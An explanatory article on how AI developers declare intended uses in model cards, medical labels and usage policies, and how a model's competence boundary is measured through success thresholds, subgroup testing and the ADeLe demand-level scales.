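# What AI models are declared to be for, and what they can reliably do

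## What is a declared use, and what is a competence boundary?

The developer of an artificial intelligence model usually says what it is for, such as reading chest X-rays of adults, helping moderators find abusive comments, or serving as a general assistant for writing and programming. The users, tasks, inputs and conditions that the developer names make up the model's declared domain. Whatever the developer declares, the model will succeed on some inputs and fail on others. Its competence boundary separates the inputs it handles reliably enough from the rest.

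A model's declared domain can differ from the set of inputs it handles well. Inputs that the developer declares but the model handles poorly are an overclaim. Inputs that the model handles well but the developer left out or ruled out are unclaimed competence. Using a model outside its declared domain is off-label use, a term from medicine, where doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition that its label does not list. The risk of off-label use depends on both the declared domain and what the model handles well, but a reader of the declaration sees only the declared domain.

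### Where developers declare a domain

The model card is the form of declaration most particular to AI. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- or two-page document containing test results for different groups of people and a section on intended use. That section has three fields. Under "Primary intended uses", the developer states the tasks, which can be as broad as recognising plants worldwide or limited to plants in the Pacific Northwest. "Primary intended users" might be hobbyists or businesses. "Out-of-scope uses" lists things people might wrongly try with the model, and is modelled on warning labels for food and toys. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which anyone can check by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text.

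Some declarations concern how a model is used more than what input it receives. In a sample card for TOXICITY, a classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, Mitchell and colleagues listed support for human moderators as an intended use and ruled out fully automated moderation. The model could score the same comment in either case, but in the intended use, a person looks at the score before anyone deletes the comment.

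*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, argued that the 2018 fields cover who will use a model and for what, but not how. It proposed adding how the model will be used, along with a separate field for known problems that the developer will not fix. Under this scheme, a developer would probably close as invalid any safety report about a use outside the declared scope. The declaration would then help determine what counts as a defect, which gives developers a reason to declare a narrow scope.

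Developers of general-purpose models often declare broad uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes creativity, strategic planning and problems that require enhanced reasoning in the intended usage, and lists coding and a few other applications as especially suitable. This seems to cover almost any office task. The card has separate fields for known limitations, such as invented facts and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and for the uses that Google prohibits. Other developers combine the two.

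Makers of medical devices, including software, declare a domain in the label and the instructions for use. The label for the X-ray program might state the disease, the minimum patient age and that a radiologist must confirm each finding. The instructions might list the scanners that produce suitable images. Regulators use such statements, along with promotional material, to determine a product's intended use, which is a legal category with its own rules.

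A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the model card, which provides information, and the licence, which is binding. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models whose trained parameters are openly available on the repository Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 21.2% had a usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so a person who downloads Qwen may never learn of the restrictions.

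Advertising also declares what a product is for, and it can contradict the product's terms of use. In the terms for its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2025) told users that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. Android Authority pointed out that Microsoft was at the same time promoting Copilot as a help in devising business strategies. A company spokesperson described the phrase as legacy language from when Copilot began as a search companion and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. A customer who had read both the advertisement and the terms would have had to decide which one stated the product's purpose.

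### Why developers exclude a use

A developer may exclude a use because the model is bad at it, the use is harmful, the law restricts it, or the developer does not want the liability. Only the first reason concerns the model's competence.

A clear example is the other sample card in the 2018 proposal, where Mitchell and colleagues described a model that detects smiles in photographs and declared it unsuitable for detecting emotion. The people who labelled the training photographs had marked physical appearance, not the feeling behind it, so the model could not learn to tell a happy smile from a polite one.

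Often, though, a developer leaves a use out for the weaker reason that nobody has tested it. Meta's card for its Llama 4 family of models is an example. Microsoft's copy for its cloud customers, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, says that image understanding was tested with up to five input images, but The Decoder reported good results with up to eight in Meta's own evaluations. The copy that NVIDIA hosts also lists only 12 supported languages, against 200 in the training data, and Meta lets developers adapt the models to other languages if they follow its licence and policy. A language missing from the list may work badly or perfectly well, and its absence is mainly evidence of what Meta was prepared to support.

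Exclusions for harm, by contrast, tend to cover tasks the model could help with, since those are where a ban matters most. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit weapons development, scams and malicious hacking. Google prohibits using Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous and illicit activities, but in Google DeepMind's own safety tests, the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The answers showed some ability in a prohibited area, though they were generally not complete or novel enough to help an attacker significantly.

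When a use is restricted for legal reasons, the same task can be allowed for one purpose and prohibited for another. OpenAI bars customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except where medical or safety reasons make it necessary, and the EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. A model is no better at recognizing tiredness in a face when the purpose is preventing accidents than when it is appraising staff. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar case from clinical research, in which an assistant meant to answer questions about configuring a software platform is asked for a diagnosis. Answering could breach regulations or professional norms even if the diagnosis is right.

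Liability is harder to prove as a motive because developers seldom state it. In its October 2025 policy, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Lawyers at Baker Donelson interpreted the change as an attempt to limit liability and told clients that the tools would keep answering such questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interprets such disclaimers the same way. Concern about bad advice may well have been a motive too. OpenAI's current policy rewords the rule to cover people who build or offer tools that give others such advice.

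Commercial interest is a possible fifth reason. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for its products. The company says this is for safety, because a copy could acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. But the rule applies only to potential competitors, which suggests that competition is also a reason.

These reasons are often combined in one list. Meta's out-of-scope field for Llama 4 includes illegal uses, uses that break its policy or licence, and unsupported languages and capabilities. A card template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) likewise puts applications the model was not designed for and potential misuse under one heading. A hospital or school reading such a list cannot tell which uses are excluded because the model may answer badly and which because they would breach a contract. Exceptions sometimes show that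 an exclusion is about permission rather than ability. OpenAI may approve an otherwise prohibited use for a particular partner, subject to safeguards, but the approval does not make the model more capable.

### How to define the competence boundary

Competence needs a definition that makes no mention of permission. Let x be a request that a user might bring, and let P(success | x) be the probability that the model deals with it successfully. The probability is necessary because a model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Choose a success threshold t, such as 0.9. The competent set is then

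C(t) = { x : P(success | x) ≥ t }

and the competence boundary is the edge of that set. If D stands for the declared domain, overclaim consists of the requests in D but not in C(t), and unclaimed competence of those in C(t) but not in D. Somebody also has to decide what success means: a correct diagnosis, say, or a correct diagnosis with the right degree of urgency.

Raising t can only shrink the set. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) measured by how much. In the study, GPT-4o answered 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, 100 times each. The model passed about 35 more questions when it had to be right in at least 51 of the 100 attempts than when it had to be right in all of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so only the pattern matters here. The report suggests requiring 100% for work that tolerates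 no errors, 90% where people would accept a human rate of error, and a bare majority where the user can ask several times and take the most common answer.

The effect can be much larger for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by how long their tasks take a human expert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, or 80%. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the general formula. The longest task an agent can do with success rate p is

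h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take invented values of 16 hours for h and 0.5 for β. At a threshold of 80% the horizon is one hour, and at 95% it is under three minutes. "It can do two days' work" and "it can be trusted for three minutes" would both be true of this agent.

### What else moves the boundary

A new version of a model can have a different competence boundary even when its declared use stays the same. The first version of TOXICITY performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its developers worked on the bias, and by the fifth version it performed much more evenly across such terms. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card gave both versions the same intended use, and they urged developers to update the card with every release. Developers now have to do this often. On Google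 DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the entry for Gemini 4 Argon is dated six weeks after the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Prompt wording also moves the competence boundary, sometimes by changing which questions a model can answer without much changing how many. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 198 questions beginning with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The phrasing made no significant difference on average, but the polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question, and the command raised it by 63 on another. Removing an instruction about the format of the answer reduced the number of questions the model passed by roughly 17 at the 100% threshold but made no significant difference at 51%, so the effect of a prompt change also depends on the threshold.

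A model's competence boundary depends heavily on who is using it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), researchers asked students to describe eight programming problems in plain language to an older code-writing model. The students' average success rate was 24%, counting every failed attempt, and they eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student got a problem right only after 32 attempts. The students were persistent, but they had trouble describing the problems in a way the model could turn into working code. An experienced programmer might well have found a wider competence boundary for the same model.

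Tools have a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro alone has no information about events after January 2025, but it can look them up with a search engine. A full statement of competence therefore includes the threshold, the model version, the prompt, the tools and the kind of user. Testing the bare model establishes only that model's boundary, which may differ from the boundary of the product a customer buys.

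### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose an operator sorts 1,000 real requests to a deployed model by whether they fall inside the declared domain and whether the model handles them well enough to meet the chosen threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Handled well | Handled badly | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 700 | 100 (overclaim) | 800 | 12.5% |
| Undeclared | 120 (unclaimed competence) | 80 | 200 | 40% |
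| All requests | 820 | 180 | 1,000 | 18% |

The model fails on 100 of the 800 requests covered by the label (12.5%) and 80 of the 200 outside it (40%). The label therefore helps predict failure, since an off-label request is about three times as likely to go wrong. Yet 60% of off-label requests succeed, and more than half of all failures occur on requests the label covers, because most requests are of that kind.

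The result depends on the threshold. If the operator raised it, and 60 of the declared requests and 30 of the undeclared ones no longer qualified, the failure rates would be 20% and 55%. Most off-label requests would then fail, although neither the model nor the label had changed.

Not every off-label success is welcome, either. If some of the 120 were requests for help with fraud, answering them well would be the worst outcome in the table. But if all 200 off-label requests were harmless and lawful, and the operator refused them all, that would prevent 80 failures and turn away 120 people whom the model would have served well. The 100 failures inside the label would remain.

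## How precise are the declarations that developers publish?

An operator can tell whether a request falls within a program's declared uses only if the declaration is precise enough. Many published declarations are too vague. If a maker writes only that its program analyses chest X-rays, a hospital cannot tell whether that covers children, or patients lying in intensive care. If the program then fails on a child's X-ray, nobody can say whether the maker overclaimed or the hospital used it outside its declared purpose.

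### Intended-use statements in radiology

Declarations should be most precise in medicine, where the law requires them. A manufacturer needs an intended-use statement to sell medical software in the EU, and the clinical evidence it must supply depends on what the statement covers. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, examined what these statements contained. In 2022 they contacted the vendors of all 203 products on a public list of radiology AI approved for sale in the EU, and got no reply about 46 of them. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, they had 139 statements.

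The EU's definition of intended purpose does not list the elements a statement needs, so the researchers took six from international standards for medical devices.

| Element | Statements that mention it (of 139) |
|---|---|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Body part or tissue | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Intended users | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) |
| Setting of use | 24 (17%) |

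Only seven of the 139 statements had all six elements, and 78 had three or fewer. Most vendors explained what the software did and which part of the body it examined. Few named the patients or the setting, although a program trained on one population can do badly on another, and one designed for screening may be unsafe in ordinary clinical use. One vendor described its product as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities", without naming the abnormalities, the body part or the patients.

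Riskier products did not reliably have fuller statements. In the lowest risk class, 45 of 52 statements named the medical condition, compared with 4 of 9 in the highest class in the sample. Nine products are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that vendors took more care where mistakes would matter more.

The audit recorded only whether an element was present, so even vague statements could count. For example, one statement counted as naming its patients because it referred to screening mammograms of "the female population", though it gave no ages. Hospitals may find some of the missing details in a product's instructions, which the audit did not cover. The results are also getting old, and 107 of the products held certificates under EU rules that a newer regulation has since replaced. Statements for the 32 products certified under the newer regulation named the patients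 more often (31% against 18%) but the condition less often (53% against 67%).

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found disclaimers in 56 vendor statements and judged that 13 of these disclaimers contradicted the vendor's claims. One vendor wrote that its chest X-ray program lists suspected findings and locates them on the image, then said that nobody should use it for diagnosis or to help decide on a patient's care. It is hard to see what else the program could be used for. The contradiction is less clear in seven of the 13, which told users to act "per the standard of care", because a radiologist could do that while also looking at the software's output.

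### Model cards

No comparable law makes developers publish a model card, and for a long time most did not. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories they found on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a card, though the paper gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so those without cards were mostly models that few people used.

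The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. The shares were higher among the 100 most-downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. A keyword search may miss limitations mentioned under another heading, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between training and limitations sections.

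Even the cards with the right sections often didn't define the limits of the declared domain. Among the sections on uses, 58.2% described the task the developer built the model for, and 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses. The limitations sections contained some precise statements, such as a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. General disclaimers such as "not intended for production", which don't indicate which inputs the model would get wrong, appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections among the top 100 models.

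A Hugging Face employee took an average of 40 minutes each to write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models whose documentation the researchers left unchanged. So neither the time required nor a fear of putting users off seems a good reason for having no card. But 40 minutes is enough only to collect what people already know about a model, and a useful limitations section often requires new tests. That may be why the sections on uses and limitations are the hardest to write, according to Hugging Face's own user research.

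Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the most popular open models now have a card, but a card can still leave out most of the information it should contain. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things that a developer should explain, drawn from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Five of the ten cards came from a group that the earlier studies had praised, and the other five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 items, and the five trending cards covered 11.

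Almost all of these cards stated intended uses, but fewer mentioned limitations or inappropriate uses. One that did was the card for the image generator FLUX.1-dev, which warned against using the model for fact-checking. For anyone trying to find the competence boundary, the most important omission is the factors that affect accuracy, which for a speech recogniser might include the speaker's accent and the noise in the room. Mitchell and colleagues gave these factors their own section in the original proposal, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found hardly any descriptions of them in practice. They suspect that developers treat the cards as marketing. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each omission is, but five of them were chosen because other researchers had considered them good.

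All ten cards gave information about training or evaluation but, as Liang and colleagues noted, test results usually come as one average. An average can hide where the errors fall. A model that scores 90% may fail on one in ten inputs of every kind, or on every input of one kind that makes up a tenth of the test. A user who brings only that kind of input would be much better off knowing which is true.

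### General-purpose models

The largest developers declare a few exact limits, such as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff or Llama 4's list of supported languages, but they describe their models' purposes very broadly. Google, for example, intends Gemini for "strategic planning", which could mean a small firm planning to open a second shop or a government planning for a flood. Neither could tell from that phrase how good the plan will be.

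Usage policies are often more specific than the cards, but they cover what users are permitted to do. OpenAI's bans on scams and on inferring employees' emotions don't help a customer who wants to know whether a model can summarise a contract without leaving out a clause. A use can therefore comply with the policy and match the card's intended uses even if the developer has not stated that the model does it reliably.

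### The US disclosure rule for predictive tools

US regulators went further for predictive tools in the federally certified software that hospitals use to keep patient records. One example is an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. The certification rule set out in *Decision support interventions* (2024) required developers to describe each predictive tool they supplied as part of this software, including its intended use, patients and users, and its role in decisions, such as whether it informs a clinician's judgement or replaces it. Under the heading "Cautioned out-of-scope use", developers also had to name tasks, situations or populations for which they advised against the tool, along with known risks and limitations.

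The rule required developers to state a tool's intended and out-of-scope uses, but it let them mark some of the evidence as unavailable, including any validation on outside data and the tool's accuracy at the hospital using it. A hospital could therefore count on learning which patients a sepsis alert was for, but it might not learn whether anyone had tested the alert on patients from elsewhere.

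The duty began in January 2025 and is about to end. In December 2025, the health department's technology office published a proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It proposed to cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria and, in ASTP/ONC's summary, to "fully remove" what the office called the AI model card requirements. In October 2026 the office, now known as ONC, decided to cut only 14 criteria but adopted the AI change in full, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Developers will no longer have to provide the descriptions or follow the existing requirements for managing the tools' risks.

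Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a medical blog, gives the effective date as 28 December and summarises the office's reasons. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. This is consistent with the old rule, which required access only for "a limited set of identified users" and let a hospital choose its AI committee as those users. The argument about the FDA is also weak because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

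Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, if they know what to ask. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) gives physicians a list of warning signs, including an intended use as broad as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" (outpatient care) and the absence of any exclusions. The guide also suggests specific questions, such as whether a skin cancer tool was designed for the scalp and hands as well as other skin. A large hospital may have the bargaining power to get answers, but a small practice may have to accept the product without them.

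### Can a general-purpose model have a precise label?

Developers of general-purpose models can reasonably object that nobody could write such a label for their models. A sepsis alert has one task, and its maker can name the patients and users. People choose a language model's tasks after its release, so the developer cannot list them in advance. Success also depends on the prompt, the tools and the user, and the developer controls only some of these. The developer also doesn't know what failure rate each user can accept. A developer that tried to supply van Leeuwen's six elements might have to put "anyone" for the users and "anywhere" for the setting, which would complete the label but leave it useless.

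A company that builds a product on the model can more easily write a precise declaration, because it makes many of these choices itself. For example, a company that sells a program for drafting letters to patients leaving hospital can name the wards, the languages and the doctor who must approve each letter, and it can test one prompt with one version of the model.

Some declarations are already precise. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reproduced a complete statement for a program that assesses the risk of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. It covers people at risk whom a neurologist has recommended for the test, and it names neurologists and specialised radiologists as the users. The stated output is a rating of high or low risk of having dementia or progressing to it within 24 months of the scan. A hospital can check nearly all of this before using the program, whatever kind of model it uses.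 Liang and colleagues found a model card on Hugging Face for "a fine-tuned model for generating tweets related to Indian politics". A model adapted in this way can have a narrow declared purpose even if the original model could write about almost anything.

Documentation can follow the same division. Puhlfürß and colleagues' comparison covered IBM's fact sheets, which describe a whole AI system, while a model card describes only the model. The fact sheets include a question about how the system alerts users to inputs it cannot handle, which only the system's builder can answer.

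The reply works less well for general assistants such as Copilot, where the product is almost as broad as the model. Product makers also depend on the model's developer for facts they cannot easily find out, such as which languages were common in the training data. The objection shows only that a developer cannot describe every task. The developer can still publish success rates for the tasks it has tested, with the prompts and tools it used, and mark the rest as untested. A hospital that wanted to use the model in Welsh would then know that it had to run its own test. It could not tell this from a list of supported languages that leaves Welsh out.

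## How is the boundary of a model's competence measured?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can do what its developer declares is to run it on inputs of the declared kind and count the successes. If the inputs are a random sample of those that users will bring, the success rate is a fair estimate of how often the model will succeed in use. But, like the averages on model cards, it does not show which kinds of input the model tends to fail on. Finding the competence boundary requires either separate results for different kinds of input or a way to tell how hard each input is.

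### Testing a sample of the declared domain

Suppose a developer tests its chest X-ray program on 1,000 images. Of these, 940 show patients who could stand for the X-ray, and 60 show patients lying in intensive care. The program reads 98% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second. Its average is

0.94 × 98% + 0.06 × 70% = 96.3%

A hospital that sees only the average accuracy has no reason to suspect that the program misreads almost a third of the intensive-care images. If the hospital requires 90% accuracy, declaring the program fit to read those images is an overclaim.

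The remedy is to report each group separately, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards. Unfortunately, a small group proves little, even when the model makes no mistakes on it. Suppose the program had read all 60 intensive-care images correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would give such a clean result only a 5% chance:

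(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 cases without a mistake, the bound is 5%. A program that makes a mistake on one intensive-care patient in 20 therefore has about a 5% chance of getting all 60 right.

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One failure in n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is nearly 8% for 60 cases. Only 6% of the images come from intensive care, so a random sample would need about 5,000 images to include 300 from intensive care. Collecting extra intensive-care images and giving that group its proper weight in the average needs fewer images overall.

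The number of groups grows quickly, though. Two sexes, five age bands and three makes of scanner give 30 combinations, and 300 clean cases for each would take 9,000 images. A tester who searches 30 groups will probably find some that look weak by chance, so a weak group found this way needs a second test on new images.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Sixty images of 15 patients may provide little more information than 15 images of different patients, because a program that misreads one image of a patient will often misread the others. Similarly, Meincke and colleagues' repeated trials of the language model GPT-4o measured its success on each question very precisely, but their sample of the wider subject was still only 198 questions.

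A tester can draw a sample only if the declaration defines what to sample from. For the X-ray program, the hospital's records may supply a list of eligible patients. But nobody has a list of all the requests that count as "strategic planning", one of Gemini 3 Pro's declared uses. The tester has to choose examples, and the score measures performance on those examples more than across the declared domain.

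### Testing at new sites and on shifted data

Developers often test a program on images set aside from their own collection. These come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training images, so the program can score well by relying on something peculiar to them. If one hospital stamps a code on X-rays from its emergency department, the program may learn to associate the code with serious illness. It will score well until it is tested on images without the code. An external test, which uses data from a site that contributed nothing to the training, can expose this reliance. The US rule for hospital software let developers mark external test results as unavailable.

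The tester has to settle on the program and its settings beforehand, since adjusting them to suit the new hospital would mean testing a different product. If the score then falls, the new hospital may have more of the patients whom the program already handled badly. With 40% of images from intensive care instead of 6%, the program above would score 86.8%, although it is no worse at reading any kind of image. The program may also do worse on the same kind of patient, for example by reading 55% of intensive-care images correctly instead of 70%. A hospital can calculate the effect of its patient mix in advance from its own records and the developer's results for each group, but it has to test the program on its own images to discover a drop within a group.

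Good results at a few hospitals are weak evidence that a program will work at the next one. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound applies to hospitals as well as to images, although 3/n is too rough an approximation when n is very small. If a program works well at all five of five randomly chosen hospitals, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. Developers seldom choose hospitals at random, because they can test only at those that agree to take part, and these may have newer scanners or more staff than the rest.

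A tester can also shift the data on purpose. For example, they might add more and more background noise to a speech recogniser's test recordings until the success rate falls below the threshold, or give a language model longer and longer contracts to summarise. This locates the competence boundary along one property of the input, such as noise level or number of pages. The developer can put a page limit directly on the label, because customers can check how many pages a contract has.

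Difficulty is hard to quantify, but it can greatly affect a model's score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compared results for a mid-sized model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on several tests that developers use as evidence of reasoning. The model scored near the maximum on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. A model card that reported only one of these scores could make the model look very good or very poor at reasoning, depending on the score chosen.

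Some of the tests were also hard for reasons other than the reasoning they required. Zhou and colleagues found that GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, mostly required specialist knowledge and a moderate level of reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, required slightly less reasoning than the full set. A customer who wants help with a logic puzzle therefore learns little from a high GPQA score. To use any such result, the customer needs to know what the test questions required and how the new task compares.

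### Scoring tasks by what they demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is an attempt to provide that comparison. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a paper with the same title in April 2026. They scored each test item on 18 scales, one for each kind of demand, and then used a model's results on the items to place the model on the same scales.

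Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information, and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make a task harder without demanding more skill or knowledge. One is how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorised a common question from its training data. The other is how long the task takes. Ten easy sums that count as one question are harder to get entirely right than one easy sum, but need no more mathematical ability.

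A question about a person's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for work with quantities. A puzzle about which As are Bs might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

The researchers tried to make a level mean the same thing on every scale. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should almost always include at least one who can answer correctly. At level 4 it takes 10,000 people, and at level 5 it takes 100,000. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study. This was a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, based partly on education statistics, and the researchers did not test it by giving the questions to 100,000 people.

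The researchers drew their items from 20 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), found in papers at six AI conferences in 2024 and other venues. The benchmarks contained 63 tasks, including law school admission questions, chemical reactions, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. The researchers took up to 500 items per task, 21,996 in all. They then removed items with a doubtful answer key, ambiguous or subjective wording, or answers that were hard to mark, which left 16,108.

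Applying 18 rubrics to each item by hand would have taken a very long time, so the researchers had GPT-4o do it, which produced 289,944 scores. To check these, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's scores agreed with their final ratings at 0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement. The five had agreed with one another at 0.83 before the discussion.

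Next they ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. An item can be hard for several reasons at once, so for each point they kept only items on which no other demand was higher than the one being plotted. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points, falling from high success on easy items to low success on hard ones. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 18 abilities form its ability profile. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences.

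Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the tester includes. Llama got 62% of the natural-science items right. If the researchers had repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would have stayed the same. Two developers who use different questions can therefore report comparable abilities, if they apply the rubrics in the same way and the questions cover enough levels.

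### How an ability of 4.3 becomes a boundary

An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can be trusted with every task up to level 4.3. It means that the model would fail half the tasks at that level. To find a boundary for a stricter threshold, write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand level of the task, a is the model's ability, and k measures how steeply success falls as demand rises. Solving for d gives the highest demand at which the model still reaches a threshold t:

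d = a − ln(t / (1 − t)) / k

The table applies the formula to the item counts in the *Nature* supplement, with a = 4.3 and an assumed slope of k = 1.5. This slope is reasonable for Llama because it gives an average of about 60% on the natural-science items, close to the actual 62%.

| Required success rate | Highest demand level | Natural-science items within the boundary (of 3,785) |
|---|---|---|
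| 50% | 4.3 | 3,086 (82%) |
| 80% | 3.4 | 720 (19%) |
| 90% | 2.8 | 57 (1.5%) |
| 95% | 2.3 | 57 (1.5%) |
| 99% | 1.2 | 0 |

If the boundary is set at a 50% success rate, it lies a little above undergraduate science. At 95%, it lies a little above middle-school science, and nearly all the test items fall outside it. A developer that used the 50% boundary, an ability of 4.3, as the limit for a medical or engineering label would be declaring the model fit for thousands of items that it fails far too often. Even at level 4, which is below that limit, the formula gives a success rate of only 61%. METR's 50% time horizons likewise include tasks that a model often fails.

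A customer can't work out the boundary from a label that gives only the ability, because the boundary also depends on the slope. For the same ability, the 95% boundary would be at level 3.3 if k were 3, and at 0.4 if k were 0.75. Zhou and colleagues found that the slope varied between scales. Success fell steeply as tasks demanded more attention to detail, but much more gradually as they demanded more knowledge of the social sciences.

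The strict end of the curve also has the least evidence, with only 57 natural-science items at level 2. Even if Llama had answered all of them correctly, the 3/n bound would allow a failure rate of just over 5%, so these items alone could not establish a success rate of 95%. The estimate relies on the assumption that success follows this particular curve. For a high-stakes label, a developer would do better to use the curve to find roughly where the boundary lies, then test several hundred new items there.

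### Predicting success on a new request

A real request places several demands on a model at once, and one curve measures only one of them. A model might know enough tax law to answer a question but lack the numerical skill to finish the calculation. People are bad at predicting whether a model will succeed. In one online challenge, which Zhou and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, people did only slightly better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would get right.

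Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each of the 15 models to predict whether that model will succeed at a request. The assessor takes 19 numbers describing the request (18 demand levels and the chance of a wrong guess) and outputs a probability of success. It isn't given the model's answer, and it doesn't rely on asking the model how confident it is. Each assessor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on the model's past successes and failures.

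They compared the assessor with two others that worked from the wording of the question. One was a random forest that received the average of the words' embeddings, which are numerical codes for words. The other was a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success.

Two measures describe how well an assessor does. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If the model succeeds on 75% of the requests to which the assessor gave 80%, the gap for those requests is 0.05. An assessor needs to do well on both measures, because one that gave every request the model's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks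 but could not tell an easy request from a hard one.

The researchers tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks that they had left out of the training. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on more accurate models. Each cell shows AUROC, then calibration error.

| Test | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
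|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels separated successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned Llama's did, and they were better calibrated. Training on demand levels took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, not counting GPT-4o's scoring of the items, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

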